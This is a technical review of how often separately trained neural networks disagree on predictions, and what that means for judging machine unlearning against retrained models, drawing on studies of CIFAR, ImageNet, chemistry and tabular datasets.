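On CIFAR-100 error and disagreement match almost perfectly, but on ImageNet they are nearly nine points apart. The last two columns show where the gap comes from, because for two runs with equal error rates

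error − disagreement = (same wrong label) − (first right, second wrong)

On ImageNet, two runs give the same wrong label to 13.3% of the images, which is more than half of their errors. They agree with each other more often than either is correct. In terms of the 80% example, the majority label is correct less often than the size of the majority would suggest.

The published rates don't show why this happens on ImageNet and iNaturalist. The networks trained on these datasets may have fitted their training data less closely. Nakkiran and Bansal proposed their rule for classifiers that fit the training set exactly, and the networks of Jiang and colleagues nearly did.

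Training choices can also make the disagreement rate differ from the test error rate. Co-distillation lowered disagreement on CIFAR-100 by about nine points but error by only about three. In a more extreme case, two majority votes, each taken over very many runs, would almost always give the same label, even when it is wrong. Linear models also disagree very little between runs, whatever their error rate. Jordan explains that their training has a single best solution, which every run reaches.

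Test error is therefore an unreliable substitute for a measured seed baseline. On ImageNet, using it would set the baseline at 24% instead of 15%. An unlearned model that differed from a retrained one on 20% of images would then seem within the normal range, although its disagreement exceeded the measured baseline by almost five points.

### The objections of Kirsch and Gal

The equality attracted attention mainly because it seemed to offer a way to estimate error without labels. Kirsch and Gal object that this use is circular. The proof requires calibration on the same inputs whose error is being estimated, and checking that calibration takes true labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the critique.

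Good calibration on one set of images may not carry over to another, which limits the method's usefulness. Kirsch and Gal took 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, sorted the test images by disagreement, and measured calibration on larger and larger portions, starting with the images on which the networks agreed most. Calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, even on CIFAR-10's own test set. It was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Estimating error from disagreement is therefore least justified on the inputs where it would be most useful.

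They also argue that the theorem explains less than it seems to. This form of calibration is such a strong condition that the equality follows from it almost immediately, and the proof doesn't require separately trained models. Suppose a single calibrated network gives "fox" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, and someone draws labels at random with those probabilities. Two draws differ 32% of the time, just as two runs do in the example above, although only one network is involved. The theorem doesn't explain why changing the seed makes networks spread their answers in roughly calibrated proportions, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove this.

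The observed pattern holds despite the critique. In the same experiment, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the gap between the two leveled off even as calibration worsened. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the proposed calibration measures don't explain the pattern. The results of Jiang and colleagues also suggest this. They proved that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed their measure of calibration error. In the four conditions of their 100-model experiment, that limit was between 0.044 and 0.101, while the actual gaps were only 0.012 to 0.033.

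### Inputs unlike the training data

Estimating error without labels would be most valuable when a model is given a new kind of input, such as scans from another hospital. Jiang and colleagues tried this with PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained each pair of networks on one style and tested it on all four. For pretrained networks, disagreement was close to error for most combinations of training and test style. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

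A weaker relationship between agreement and accuracy holds more widely. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 pairs of familiar and shifted test sets. For each pair of networks, they plotted agreement on the shifted inputs against agreement on the familiar ones, after a rescaling that stretches values near 0% and 100%. On many datasets, the points fell close to a straight line, and plotting accuracy the same way gave a line with almost the same slope and intercept. For satellite images, the slopes were 0.954 for agreement and 0.952 for accuracy.

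This suggests a procedure that needs no labels for the new inputs. A researcher fits the line for agreement, takes a model's known accuracy on familiar inputs, and reads off the predicted accuracy on the shifted ones. Where the line held, the predictions were wrong by 2 percentage points or less on average. The procedure doesn't require agreement to equal accuracy or the two networks to share a design.

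The relationships aren't always linear. For images of cancer tissue, R² was 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy, and for wildlife photographs the two slopes were far apart (0.41 and 0.70). Baek and colleagues found that when one relationship was weak, the other tended to be weak too, so a scattered plot of agreement, which requires no labels, is a warning that accuracy may not follow a line either.

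*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the question mathematically for a simplified network that predicts numbers. It measured disagreement as the average squared difference between two predictions. Whether an exact line appears depends on which sources of randomness the two models share, the size of the network and the penalty for large weights. When the line appears, it has the same slope as the line for error but can sit at a different height. If the heights also differ for classifiers, accuracy estimates read from the agreement line would all be too high or all be too low.

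### 60,000 runs of one recipe

The formula for a single input also helps to explain why accuracy barely changes between runs that give different labels to hundreds of images. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Jordan, who trained 60,000 copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. The standard deviation across runs was 0.149 percentage points, and the best run was 1.4 points ahead of the worst.

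A gap of 1.4 points could easily be mistaken for a real improvement. To test whether the higher-scoring networks were actually better, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Training with many seeds and keeping the best run would therefore have raised the score on those particular images, with almost no benefit on new ones. After very short training, however, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

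He then checked whether errors on different images were related. For example, 36.2% of the networks got image 776 right and 60.7% got image 796 right. If the two outcomes were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the share expected under independence by more than 2 percentage points.

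### From variance in accuracy to changed predictions

Let ε_i be the share of runs that mislabel image i. In any one run, the result on that image is like the toss of a biased coin, with variance ε_i(1 − ε_i). If the tosses are independent, then over n images

variance of accuracy = (1/n²) × Σ_i ε_i(1 − ε_i)

From the 60,000 runs, Jordan calculated a predicted standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the observed 0.149.

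The predicted figure can also be used to calculate how many images change between right and wrong from one run to the next, though the paper does not do this. On 10,000 images, 0.145 percentage points is 14.5 images. The square of 14.5, about 210, is the sum of all the terms ε_i(1 − ε_i). The probability that one of two runs is right about image i and the other wrong is 2ε_i(1 − ε_i), twice the term in the sum. The expected number of such images is therefore about 420, or 4.2% of the test set.

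The full disagreement rate must be somewhat higher than 4.2%, because two runs can also give different wrong labels to the same image. That fits the 5.19% Jordan measured between seeds after 128 epochs.

Accuracy can be stable across runs even when individual predictions are not, because the gains and losses nearly cancel. Of the 420 images, about half are classified correctly only by the first run and half only by the second. Which run is right on a given image is like the toss of a fair coin, so the two groups typically differ by about √420, or 20 images. The two runs therefore differ in accuracy by about 0.2 points, although the number of images on which exactly one of them is right is about 20 times larger than that difference. A person whose case is among the 420 would still get a correct prediction from one run and an incorrect one from the other.

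With a million similar test images, 4.2% would still change between right and wrong from one run to the next, but the typical imbalance due to chance would fall from 0.2 points to 0.02. Jordan estimates that, on an unlimited supply of similar images, the accuracy of these networks would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points across seeds. Equal test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an unlearned and a retrained model make the same predictions, because two retrained models would also have nearly equal accuracy despite getting different images wrong.

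With two classes, the link between accuracy and disagreement is especially direct. Exactly one of two runs is right whenever they disagree, so if errors are independent

variance of accuracy = disagreement rate / (2n)

If the collection of runs is also calibrated, the error rate can replace the disagreement rate. Jordan proved a version of this formula and tested it on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. Its predictions closely matched the measured spread (R² = 0.996). The usual textbook formula does worse because it treats every image as equally likely to be misclassified. For the ten-class networks, it overestimates the variance by a factor of about 2.5, since most images are classified correctly by nearly every run and so add almost nothing to the variance.

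Many papers report the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds but not the disagreement rate. Multiplying the variance by 2n, where n is the number of test inputs, estimates the share of inputs on which exactly one of two runs is right, but only if errors on different inputs are independent. After 4 epochs of training, the networks in the 60,000-run study had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, where independent errors would have produced 0.22. The estimated share is 63% using 0.56 and about 10% using 0.22. The 10% estimate is the right one, because the extra variation comes from runs that were better or worse across the whole test set.

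Errors can also be correlated after full training. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. He estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger, so some seeds really did produce better versions of the larger model. True accuracy also varies more on unfamiliar inputs. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points for ordinary test photographs and 0.257 for sketches of the same kinds of object. The differences between pretraining seeds described earlier are far more extreme. On inputs like these, a single retrained model may be unusually good or bad, so an unlearning test that includes them needs several retrained models for comparison, even if one pair is enough on ordinary test images.

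## Models retrained on changed data: updates, resampling and arbitrary decisions

The seed baseline compares models trained on the same data. Deletion changes the data, so an original model and a retrained one can disagree because of the new training run, the missing examples, or both. Judging the effect of a deletion therefore requires knowing how much more the two models disagree than they would if only the seed had changed.

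The formula for a single input extends to this case. Let p_k be the share of runs on the full data that give an input the label k, and q_k the share of runs on the reduced data that do so. With separate seeds, one run of each kind disagrees with probability 1 − Σ p_k q_k. Subtracting the average of the two seed baselines leaves

disagreement added by the data change = ½ Σ_k (p_k − q_k)²

Suppose a deletion lowers the share of runs that answer "fox" from 80% to 70%, and all other runs answer "dog". The seed baseline, the rate at which two runs on the same data disagree, is 32% before the deletion and 42% after it, an average of 37%. A run on the full data disagrees with a run on the reduced data 38% of the time, so the ten-point shift in answers adds only one point of disagreement. If the deletion instead reversed a label that every run agreed on, it would add 100 points. The disagreement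 rate therefore rises sharply when a deletion overturns stable predictions but barely changes when it shifts unstable ones.

Directly measuring how much a training example shifts the probability of a predicted label takes many models. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of methods for tracing predictions back to training examples, notes that the number of models grows with 1/σ², where σ is the desired standard error. If two labels are equally likely across seeds, estimating the shift with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 5,000 runs with the example and 5,000 without it.

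### Retraining on resampled chemistry data

*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* tests a much larger change in the data than most deletions would make. It covers nine two-class tasks from chemistry and materials science, such as predicting whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. To imitate collecting the training data again, the researchers drew bootstrap resamples, each made by picking N examples at random, with replacement, from the N training examples. A resample repeats some of the original examples and omits about 37% of them, and two resamples share only about 40% of the original examples.

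For each task, the researchers trained ten small networks on ten resamples and compared all 45 pairs on a fixed test set. They also tested groups of five networks, averaging the probabilities within each group. The table gives the disagreement rates.

| Task | Training examples | Single networks | Groups of five trained on one resample | Groups of five trained on five resamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
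| Drug-induced liver injury (DILI) | 304 | 16.8% | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| Processing by an enzyme (CYP2D6) | 427 | 13.3% | 13.4% | 6.1% |
| Blocking a transport protein (Pgp) | 780 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 5.9% |
| Blocking an enzyme (BACE) | 968 | 16.1% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| Light-emitting molecules (TADF) | 1,007 | 12.7% | 12.2% | 6.7% |
| Heat stability of porous crystals (MOF) | 1,251 | 21.8% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
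| Entry into the brain (BBB-Martins) | 1,300 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Entry into the brain (BBBP) | 1,305 | 8.5% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Causing mutations (AMES) | 4,658 | 15.2% | 14.6% | 8.0% |

Single networks disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test examples, while their accuracies differed by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average. As with the image classifiers, much of this contrast arises because each network is right on some examples the other gets wrong, and these differences largely cancel in the accuracy totals. On the porous crystals, two networks disagreed on about 137 of 627 test examples. If a fair coin toss decided which network was right in each disagreement, their accuracies would differ by 1.5 points on average, which matches the observed gap. On AMES, the same calculation gives 0.9 points, but the observed gap was 1.6, so some resamples probably produced better networks than others.

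The study does not report disagreement from seeds alone, because each new run changed both the resample and the starting weights. The groups of five provide indirect evidence, because the networks in each group were trained on one resample and differ only in their seeds, so averaging them cancels much of the seed noise. If seeds caused most of the disagreement, these averages would disagree with each other much less often than single networks do. The disagreement rate fell substantially only on the porous crystals, and it changed by less than a point on the other eight tasks. Averaging over five resamples instead reduced disagreement by 40% to 54% on every task.

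New training data mattered less for image networks than for the chemistry networks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Jiang and colleagues, it added only about four points to the disagreement that new starting weights caused. The data may have mattered more for the chemistry networks because they were much smaller and most had far fewer training examples, but neither study tested this explanation.

As a baseline for unlearning, these rates would be too lenient, because retrained models all share one retain set.

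Disagreement also varied widely within a task, which the averages don't show. On BBB-Martins, where 78% of the test molecules can enter the brain, networks disagreed on 5.2% of those molecules and on 18.0% of the ones that can't. Rankings were even less stable than labels. When two networks each listed the ten AMES molecules they scored highest, the lists had on average fewer than one molecule in common. A laboratory that tests only the top ten would therefore test almost entirely different molecules depending on which network it used.

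### Predicting which labels will flip

A second training run can show which predictions are likely to change when a model is retrained. In the chemistry study, the researchers trained one extra network on a new resample, ranked the test examples by disagreement between the two networks, and took the top 30%. Those examples accounted for 48% to 83% of all flips among the ten networks, depending on the task, compared with an expected 30% for a random selection of the same size.

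One extra run can't find every fragile prediction, because two runs agree half the time even when an example is equally likely to get either of two labels. Ranking by all ten networks raised the figure to 58% to 100%, but this is best read as an upper bound because the same ten networks supplied both the ranking and the flips. The uncertainty in a single network's probabilities was a weaker guide than measured disagreement. The most uncertain tenth of examples accounted for 21% to 47% of flips, compared with 25% to 60% for the tenth with the most disagreement.

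Watson-Daniels and colleagues asked whether models trained on the old data alone can predict flips after an update. They studied the Rashomon set, the set of nearly equally good models whose error is within a chosen tolerance. Disagreement between predictions within such a set is called predictive multiplicity. Because no one can list every model in the set, they sampled it by training repeatedly with new seeds, then marked a test input as unstable if at least two of the sampled models disagreed on it.

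The small-update experiment compared a model trained on 95% of the data with one trained on all of it. In the large-update experiment, the first model was trained on only half the data. The table gives the results for ordinary networks.

| Dataset | Marked unstable | Flipped in small update | Share of those flips marked in advance | Flipped in large update | Share of those flips marked in advance |
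|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, from census data) | 4.7% | 2.8% | 73% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 2.9% | 85% | 5.0% | 47% |
| HMDA (mortgage applications) | 2.1% | 0.7% | 78% | 4.2% | 68% |

The small update, in reverse, resembles deleting 5% of the training data. The set marked most of the inputs whose predictions flipped after the update, but also many whose predictions didn't. The published rates imply that only about a quarter of the marked inputs flipped on HMDA, and a little under half on the other two datasets.

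After a large update, between a third and a half of the flips fell outside the set of inputs the team had marked as unstable. No two of the sampled models can disagree on more inputs than that set contains. On HMDA, the large update flipped twice that many, so the change in data must have added disagreement beyond what new seeds produced. The small updates flipped fewer inputs than the set contains, so the figures don't show whether the extra data added any disagreement.

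The team also tested networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty. These had more multiplicity than the ordinary networks, with 10% to 14% of inputs marked unstable. Their uncertainty estimates helped identify their own unstable predictions, but not those of the ordinary networks. The team also proved that two models from the same random training procedure have the same expected disagreement with any later model, provided nobody has looked at their predictions. A developer therefore can't expect to reduce future flips by deploying a different seed.

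### Removing one person's record

Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, tested the smallest possible deletion by removing one training example at a time, retraining, and checking which predictions changed. They fixed the seeds and switched off GPU nondeterminism so that the missing example was the only difference between runs. They did this for 100 examples in each of four datasets and for 50 in a set of face photographs.

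In one case, a 39-year-old man with an 11th-grade education was removed from the Adult census data. The original network had predicted, with 87% confidence, that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a college degree earned more than $50,000. The retrained network predicted that she did not. About 2% of all predictions in the dataset changed, including hers. Across the five datasets, every removal changed the prediction for at least one other person or item.

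Black and Fredrikson define leave-one-out unfairness for an individual as the largest change in the probability of any label that removing a single training record can cause. With fixed seeds, each probability is 0 or 1, so the average unfairness is the share of individuals whose label changes after at least one removal. This share was about 7% for a German credit dataset, 10% for Adult and 77% for a dataset of face photographs. These figures combine 50 or 100 retrainings, so they aren't comparable with the disagreement between two models. Training on the face dataset also paired photographs at random, which added noise that the researchers could not fully control.

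Linear models had far fewer flips on every dataset except the faces, and most of their flips were in low-confidence predictions. In the deep networks, many of the predictions that flipped had confidence above 0.9. Varying the seed 100 times instead of removing records had effects of similar size, larger on two datasets and smaller on two others.

In the example of the man and the woman, removing almost any other record might also have flipped her prediction, because training amplifies tiny changes. A flip under one fixed seed therefore doesn't show that the man's record carried information about the woman. Suppose the model predicts a high income for her under 60% of seeds, whether or not his record is included. Her prediction then depends on the seed, but his record has no effect on her odds, and the unfairness measure for removing it is zero under random seeds.

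Differential privacy limits this kind of unfairness by guaranteeing that one person's record can barely change the probability of any training outcome. Black and Fredrikson prove that the unfairness is at most e^ε − 1 + δ, where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, one record can change the probability of any label by at most 10.5 percentage points. Above ε = 0.7, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points and so no longer restricts the change.

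### Noise or arbitrary treatment

Some researchers regard such flips as expected noise, while others object that they make a person's treatment arbitrary.

Suppose 80% of training runs would approve each of 100 loan applicants. If the collection of runs is calibrated, 80 of the applicants would repay. A typical run approves about 80 and rejects about 20, but which applicants it rejects varies from run to run.

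On the noise view, a sound procedure behaves this way when the data can't separate the 80 from the 20. The approval odds match the repayment odds, and no run is expected to be more accurate than another. Jordan's finding that differences in test accuracy between runs were mostly due to chance supports this view for well-trained image classifiers. Its defenders would count real harm to prediction against it, such as poor calibration for some group of applicants or differences in true accuracy between runs. The confident flips that Black and Fredrikson found show that the individual networks were too confident, but they don't show that the collection of runs is miscalibrated.

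On the arbitrariness view, calibration doesn't resolve the rejected applicant's complaint, because calibration describes the group and the complaint is about one decision. Nothing in the application explains why this person was among the 20. Black and Fredrikson argue that a decision is unfair when it depends on whether a stranger applied to the same bank. They also cite a reading of European data protection law under which a lender must be able to trace a decision to details of the person's own application. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that in medicine, an update that improves average performance can change which treatment a particular patient gets.

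This side would accept a decision that stays the same after retraining, or a system that withholds automated decisions when it can't provide one. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* describes a 2022 design of the second kind, in which a group of models abstains unless a statistical test confirms that its members agree. Another option is to send fragile predictions to a human reviewer.

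Both sides can sometimes accept the same remedy. In the loan example, a majority vote over many runs would approve all 100 applicants, which would remove the variation between seeds and reduce expected error from 32% to 20%. The chemistry results suggest a limit to this remedy, since most of the disagreement from resampled data remained after averaging over seeds.

The dispute affects what counts as successful unlearning. Retraining after one person's deletion request may change decisions about other people. Under the noise view, unlearning succeeds if the unlearned model matches retrained models in distribution, but its decisions are then just as arbitrary as theirs.

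### When separately trained models must agree

Some conditions guarantee that models trained on different samples will be close. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) proves this for models that predict numbers. It measures disagreement as the average squared difference between two predictions:

D = average over x of [f₁(x) − f₂(x)]²

The two models learn from independent samples of the same population, with no coordination between them. The proof starts from an identity that relates D to the mean squared error (MSE) of each model and of their average:

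D = 2 × [MSE(f₁) + MSE(f₂) − 2 × MSE(average of f₁ and f₂)]

For example, if the true value is 10 and the models predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16. The average prediction, 11, has a squared error of 1. The identity gives 2 × (4 + 16 − 2) = 36, which equals (14 − 8)². So if averaging two models' predictions gives a squared error barely below the mean of their separate squared errors, the predictions must already be close.

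For neural networks, the next step is that the average of two networks with n internal units is itself a network with 2n units. Let R_n be the lowest error that any network with n units can achieve. If both trained networks come within ε of R_n, then

D ≤ 4 × (R_n − R_2n + ε)

If doubling the size of the network would hardly reduce the error, any two near-optimal networks of the original size must make similar predictions. Their error can still be high, because the bound depends only on how much a larger network would reduce the error. The paper proves a similar bound for decision trees that predict numbers. For gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding many simple ones one at a time, the bound on D after k rounds is proportional to 1/k, plus a term for imperfect steps.

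The theorem's main assumption is that training finds a nearly optimal network for its size, including the best arrangement of units. It does not show that ordinary training achieves this. A developer can estimate whether the learning curve is flat by training larger models, but can't easily check how far a given network is from the best possible one.

Even a small bound on D also permits substantial disagreement. Suppose predictions lie between 0 and 1, doubling the network would reduce the error from 0.100 to 0.098, and ε is 0.001. Then D can be as high as 0.012, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.11 between the two predictions. If a lender approves every applicant who scores above 0.5, a difference of that size changes the decision for many people near the cutoff. The theorem does not directly limit the disagreement rate, since every label can flip even when D is tiny,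 if all the scores are close enough to 0.5.

The result assumes that both models learn from the same population, so it may not apply after deletion. The assumption roughly holds after removing a few records at random, but not after removing everyone from one town or every example of a rare disease. The original and retrained models would then be near-optimal for different populations, and the theorem would not imply that they agree.

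## Unlearning on CIFAR-10: counting predictions that differ from a retrained model

Researchers usually compare an unlearned model with a retrained one by accuracy. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) also counted the predictions on which the two models differ. Their results show how the two measures relate and include a row for the original model before any unlearning.

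The team trained ResNet-18 networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, reaching about 84% accuracy on the 10,000 test images. Each forget set held 3,000 of the training images, and retraining used the other 42,000. The published disagreement rates are averages over three runs.

Three forget sets differed in how strongly the network had memorized their images. An image's memorization score is the probability that a trained model labels it correctly when the image is in the training data, minus the probability when it is left out. One set held the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, another the 3,000 with scores nearest to 0.5, and the third the 3,000 with the highest scores. Retrained models labeled 99.7%, 73.6% and 23.4% of these sets correctly, respectively. Another three forget sets differed in entanglement, which measures how thoroughly the forget and retain sets mix in the network's internal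 representation.

The disagreement table covers seven unlearning methods:

- **Fine-tune** continues training the original model on the retain set alone.
- **L1-sparse** does the same with a penalty that pushes many weights toward zero.
- **NegGrad** trains the model to increase its error on the forget set.
- **NegGrad+** does this while also training on the retain set.
- **Influence unlearning** estimates how leaving out the forget set would have changed the weights, then applies that change.
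- **Random-label** trains the model on the forget set with randomly chosen labels.
- **SalUn** also uses random labels, but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

### An accuracy score and a disagreement count

The paper's main score is called ToW, for "tug of war". It compares the accuracy of the unlearned and retrained models on three sets of images:

ToW = (1 − forget-set gap) × (1 − retain-set gap) × (1 − test-set gap)

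Each gap is the absolute difference between the two models' accuracies, so ToW is 1 when their accuracies match on all three sets. On the highly memorized forget set, the original model classifies every image correctly and the retrained model about 23.4% of them, a gap of 0.766. Their retain-set accuracies are equal, and their test accuracies differ by 0.014. The original model's ToW is therefore 0.234 × 1 × 0.986 = 0.231.

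The table gives ToW and the disagreement rate with the retrained model for forget sets with low, medium and high memorization. The ± figures are 95% intervals.

| Model | ToW, low | ToW, high | Disagreement, low | Disagreement, medium | Disagreement, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.988 | 0.231 | 3.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% ± 0.8 |
| Fine-tune | 0.933 | 0.760 | 6.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% ± 2.4 |
| L1-sparse | 0.914 | 0.629 | 6.7% | 10.2% | 9.8% ± 2.0 |
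| NegGrad | 0.938 | 0.325 | 5.4% | 9.1% | 14.3% ± 3.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.661 | 4.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% ± 2.7 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.986 | 0.381 | 4.0% | 9.7% | 18.5% ± 1.5 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.886 | 6.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% ± 0.5 |
| Random-label | 0.709 | 0.877 | 13.5% | 13.0% | 12.9% ± 4.4 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two measures mostly agree. They write that for the great majority of methods, highly memorized examples are harder to unlearn by either measure, and they take this as support for ToW. The rows show this pattern for six of the eight models, with ToW falling and disagreement rising from low to high memorization. The exceptions are SalUn and Random-label, whose ToW improves while their disagreement rises or barely changes.

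The measures agree much less about which method is best. On the least memorized set, they rank the eight models in the same order except that L1-sparse and SalUn trade places. On the most memorized set, ToW ranks the original model last, but that model has the second-lowest disagreement rate, after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the two orderings on this set, calculated from the published figures, is 0.21, where 1 means identical order.

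With three runs each, the intervals for the original model, fine-tuning and SalUn overlap, so their order by disagreement is uncertain. But the intervals for NegGrad, NegGrad+, influence unlearning and Random-label all lie above the original model's, so these four methods increased disagreement with the retrained model instead of reducing it.

Tuning may contribute to the difference, because the team chose each method's settings to maximize ToW. Weighting also contributes, because ToW gives the 3,000 forget images as much total influence as the 42,000 retain images, while a count over all the images weights each one equally. In that count, small losses across the retain set can outweigh a complete failure on the forget set.

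### Which images the percentages count

The paper does not state which images the disagreement percentages cover, but readers can infer this from its accuracy figures. The original model labels every retain and forget image correctly, and the retrained model labels every retain image correctly. The two models therefore differ on a training image only when the retrained model mislabels a forget image.

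For the least entangled forget set, the retrained model gets about 148 of the 3,000 forget images wrong (4.9%). That is 0.33% of the 45,000 training images, which matches the reported disagreement rate. The same calculation for all six forget sets gives these results:

| Forget set | Retrained model's error on it | Forget images that change | Share of 45,000 | Reported disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
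| Low entanglement | 4.9% | 148 | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Medium entanglement | 5.9% | 178 | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| High entanglement | 22.7% | 681 | 1.51% | 1.51% |
| Low memorization | 0.3% | 9 | 0.02% | 3.61% |
| Medium memorization | 26.4% | 792 | 1.76% | 5.08% |
| High memorization | 76.6% | 2,297 | 5.10% | 7.34% |

The three matches strongly suggest that the entanglement figures cover all 45,000 training images. The memorization figures must include images that neither model was trained on, because the two models differ on only about nine training images for the least memorized set, and 3.61% of 45,000 would be more than 1,600.

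The counts of differing predictions are consistent with a pool of all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. The original and retrained models would then disagree on 14% to 15% of the 15,000 held-out images in each of the three experiments, close to their test error of about 16%. If the pool included only the training and test images, the models would have to disagree at rates of 17% to 20%, which is less plausible but possible.

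Rates from the two groups of experiments are therefore not comparable. Retraining changed 681 predicted labels on the training images in the high-entanglement case and only nine in the low-memorization case, yet the rate is 1.5% for the first and 3.6% for the second.

One published figure also appears to be a misprint. The paper reports a 0.58% disagreement rate for Random-label on the most entangled set, but the Random-label networks mislabeled 8.1% of the retain set, which the retrained model labeled correctly. These errors alone are disagreements on 7.6% of the 45,000 training images. Excluding that figure, the original model has the lowest disagreement rate on five of the six forget sets and the second-lowest on the other.

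Counting images outside the forget set thus dilutes the effect of a deletion. If the forget set makes up a fraction f of the images counted, changing every predicted label in it adds at most f to the disagreement rate. For the training images, f is 1/15, so a 4.9% change on the forget set becomes 0.33% overall. A forget set of 30 images could add at most 0.07 percentage points. A method can therefore have a low overall disagreement rate even if it leaves the model's predictions on the forget set unchanged.

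### How doing nothing can pass

The opposite approach leaves out the training images and compares models only on ordinary test data. It is then difficult to get enough statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real effect.

Suppose two retrained models disagree on 5% of 10,000 test images. The standard error of that rate is 0.22 percentage points, or about 22 images. Even if the baseline disagreement between seeds were known exactly, a deletion would have to add about 0.6 points, or 60 changed predictions, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. If a deletion reliably changed 30 predictions, the test would miss it about 70% of the time. These illustrative figures account only for the choice of test images, and variation between training runs makes detection harder.

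Most deletions probably make a label more or less likely without reversing it. As calculated earlier, a shift of ten percentage points between two labels adds one percentage point of disagreement on that input. If a deletion had this effect on 500 of the 10,000 test images, it would add about five disagreements. Reliably detecting an effect this small would take roughly 1.5 million test images.

The original model can even disagree with a retrained model less often than a second retrained model does. In the earlier "fox" example, the rates are 38% and 42%.

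Testing on the forget set avoids the dilution, but a model that has unlearned nothing may still pass. The original model usually gives every forget image its true label, so it disagrees with the retrained model exactly where the retrained model is wrong. If the forget set is a random sample, the retrained model's error rate on it should be about the same as on test data. On CIFAR-10, that rate is often close to the seed baseline. At the rates that Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured for ResNet-56, the original model would disagree with a retrained one on about 6.0% of a random forget set, and a second retrained model would do so on about 5.7%. With 3,000 forget images, the standard error is 0.43 points, which is too large to distinguish the two rates.

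Splitting the disagreements by which model is right solves this problem. The original model would be right in all of its roughly 180 disagreements with the retrained model, while two retrained models that disagree would each be right about equally often. Accuracy on the forget set would also show this difference, since the original model would score 100% and the retrained models about 94%.

When the forget set consists of highly memorized images rather than a random sample, the original model's predictions differ from the retrained model's on 76.6% of them. The paper doesn't compare two retrained models, so we don't know how far this exceeds the seed baseline. Retrained models might agree on the natural label if most of the images are mislabeled, but they might often disagree with each other if most are ambiguous.

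Leaving the model unchanged is sometimes reasonable. On the least memorized set, retraining changed the predicted labels of only about nine of the 3,000 forget images. The best CIFAR-10 procedure that Zhao and colleagues found for a mixed forget set left the model unchanged for the least memorized third, then applied fine-tuning to the middle third and SalUn to the most memorized third. It reached a ToW of 0.965, compared with 0.849 for fine-tuning on the whole set. But a matching label doesn't show that the training image no longer influences the model, since the model's confidence could still differ.

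### Missing a deletion that took place

A test can also fail to detect a genuine deletion. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*. They used retraining as the deletion method, so failed unlearning could not explain a negative result. They trained 502 models on two image datasets and tested whether an evaluator could detect the removal of a single training image. The evaluator used a membership inference attack, which predicts from a model's responses whether a given example was in its training data.

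The attack did better than chance on average but missed many deletions when the evaluator had to keep false alarms low. The evaluator could detect some of these from internal activations it had not examined at first.

An artificial task in the same study shows how a summary of a model's outputs can hide a deletion. The training data paired each of 16 colors with each of 16 shapes once, giving 256 pairs such as "red circle". The model learned to assign a probability to each pair. The researchers removed one pair at a time, retrained, and drew 1,020 samples from the new model's outputs. They counted a pair as covered if the evaluator detected its deletion at least 90% of the time and raised a false alarm at most 5% of the time when any other pair was missing.

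| What the evaluator counted | True deletions detected | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Colors and shapes separately | 8% to 9% | 0 of 256 |
| Each color–shape pair | 99.9% | 256 of 256 |

Both kinds of evaluator received the same samples. After the red circle is deleted, 15 of the remaining 255 pairs are red, so 1,020 samples should contain about 60 red items and about 64 of any other color. That difference of four is half the count's standard deviation of about eight. But the red circle should almost never appear, while every other pair should appear about four times. The probability that a particular remaining pair is missing by chance is 1.8%.

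Counting colors and shapes separately makes a missing red circle hard to detect, because the counts include all the other red items and circles. A large pool of images obscures changes on a forget set in a similar way. More data does not always help. With 8,192 samples, one rule based on pair counts still detected every deletion, but its false alarms exceeded the 5% limit, so it covered no pairs. A simpler rule, which reported a deletion only when a pair never appeared, covered all 256.

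The study also ran the pair-count evaluator on the original model and on approximate unlearning methods. The evaluator covered no pairs for the original model and all of them for retraining, as a sound test should. With 256 pairs, it covered 16.5% for the best approximate method in the main comparison. A method that only increased the model's error on the deleted pair triggered the alarm every time, but it also did so for pairs that should have remained, so its coverage was zero.

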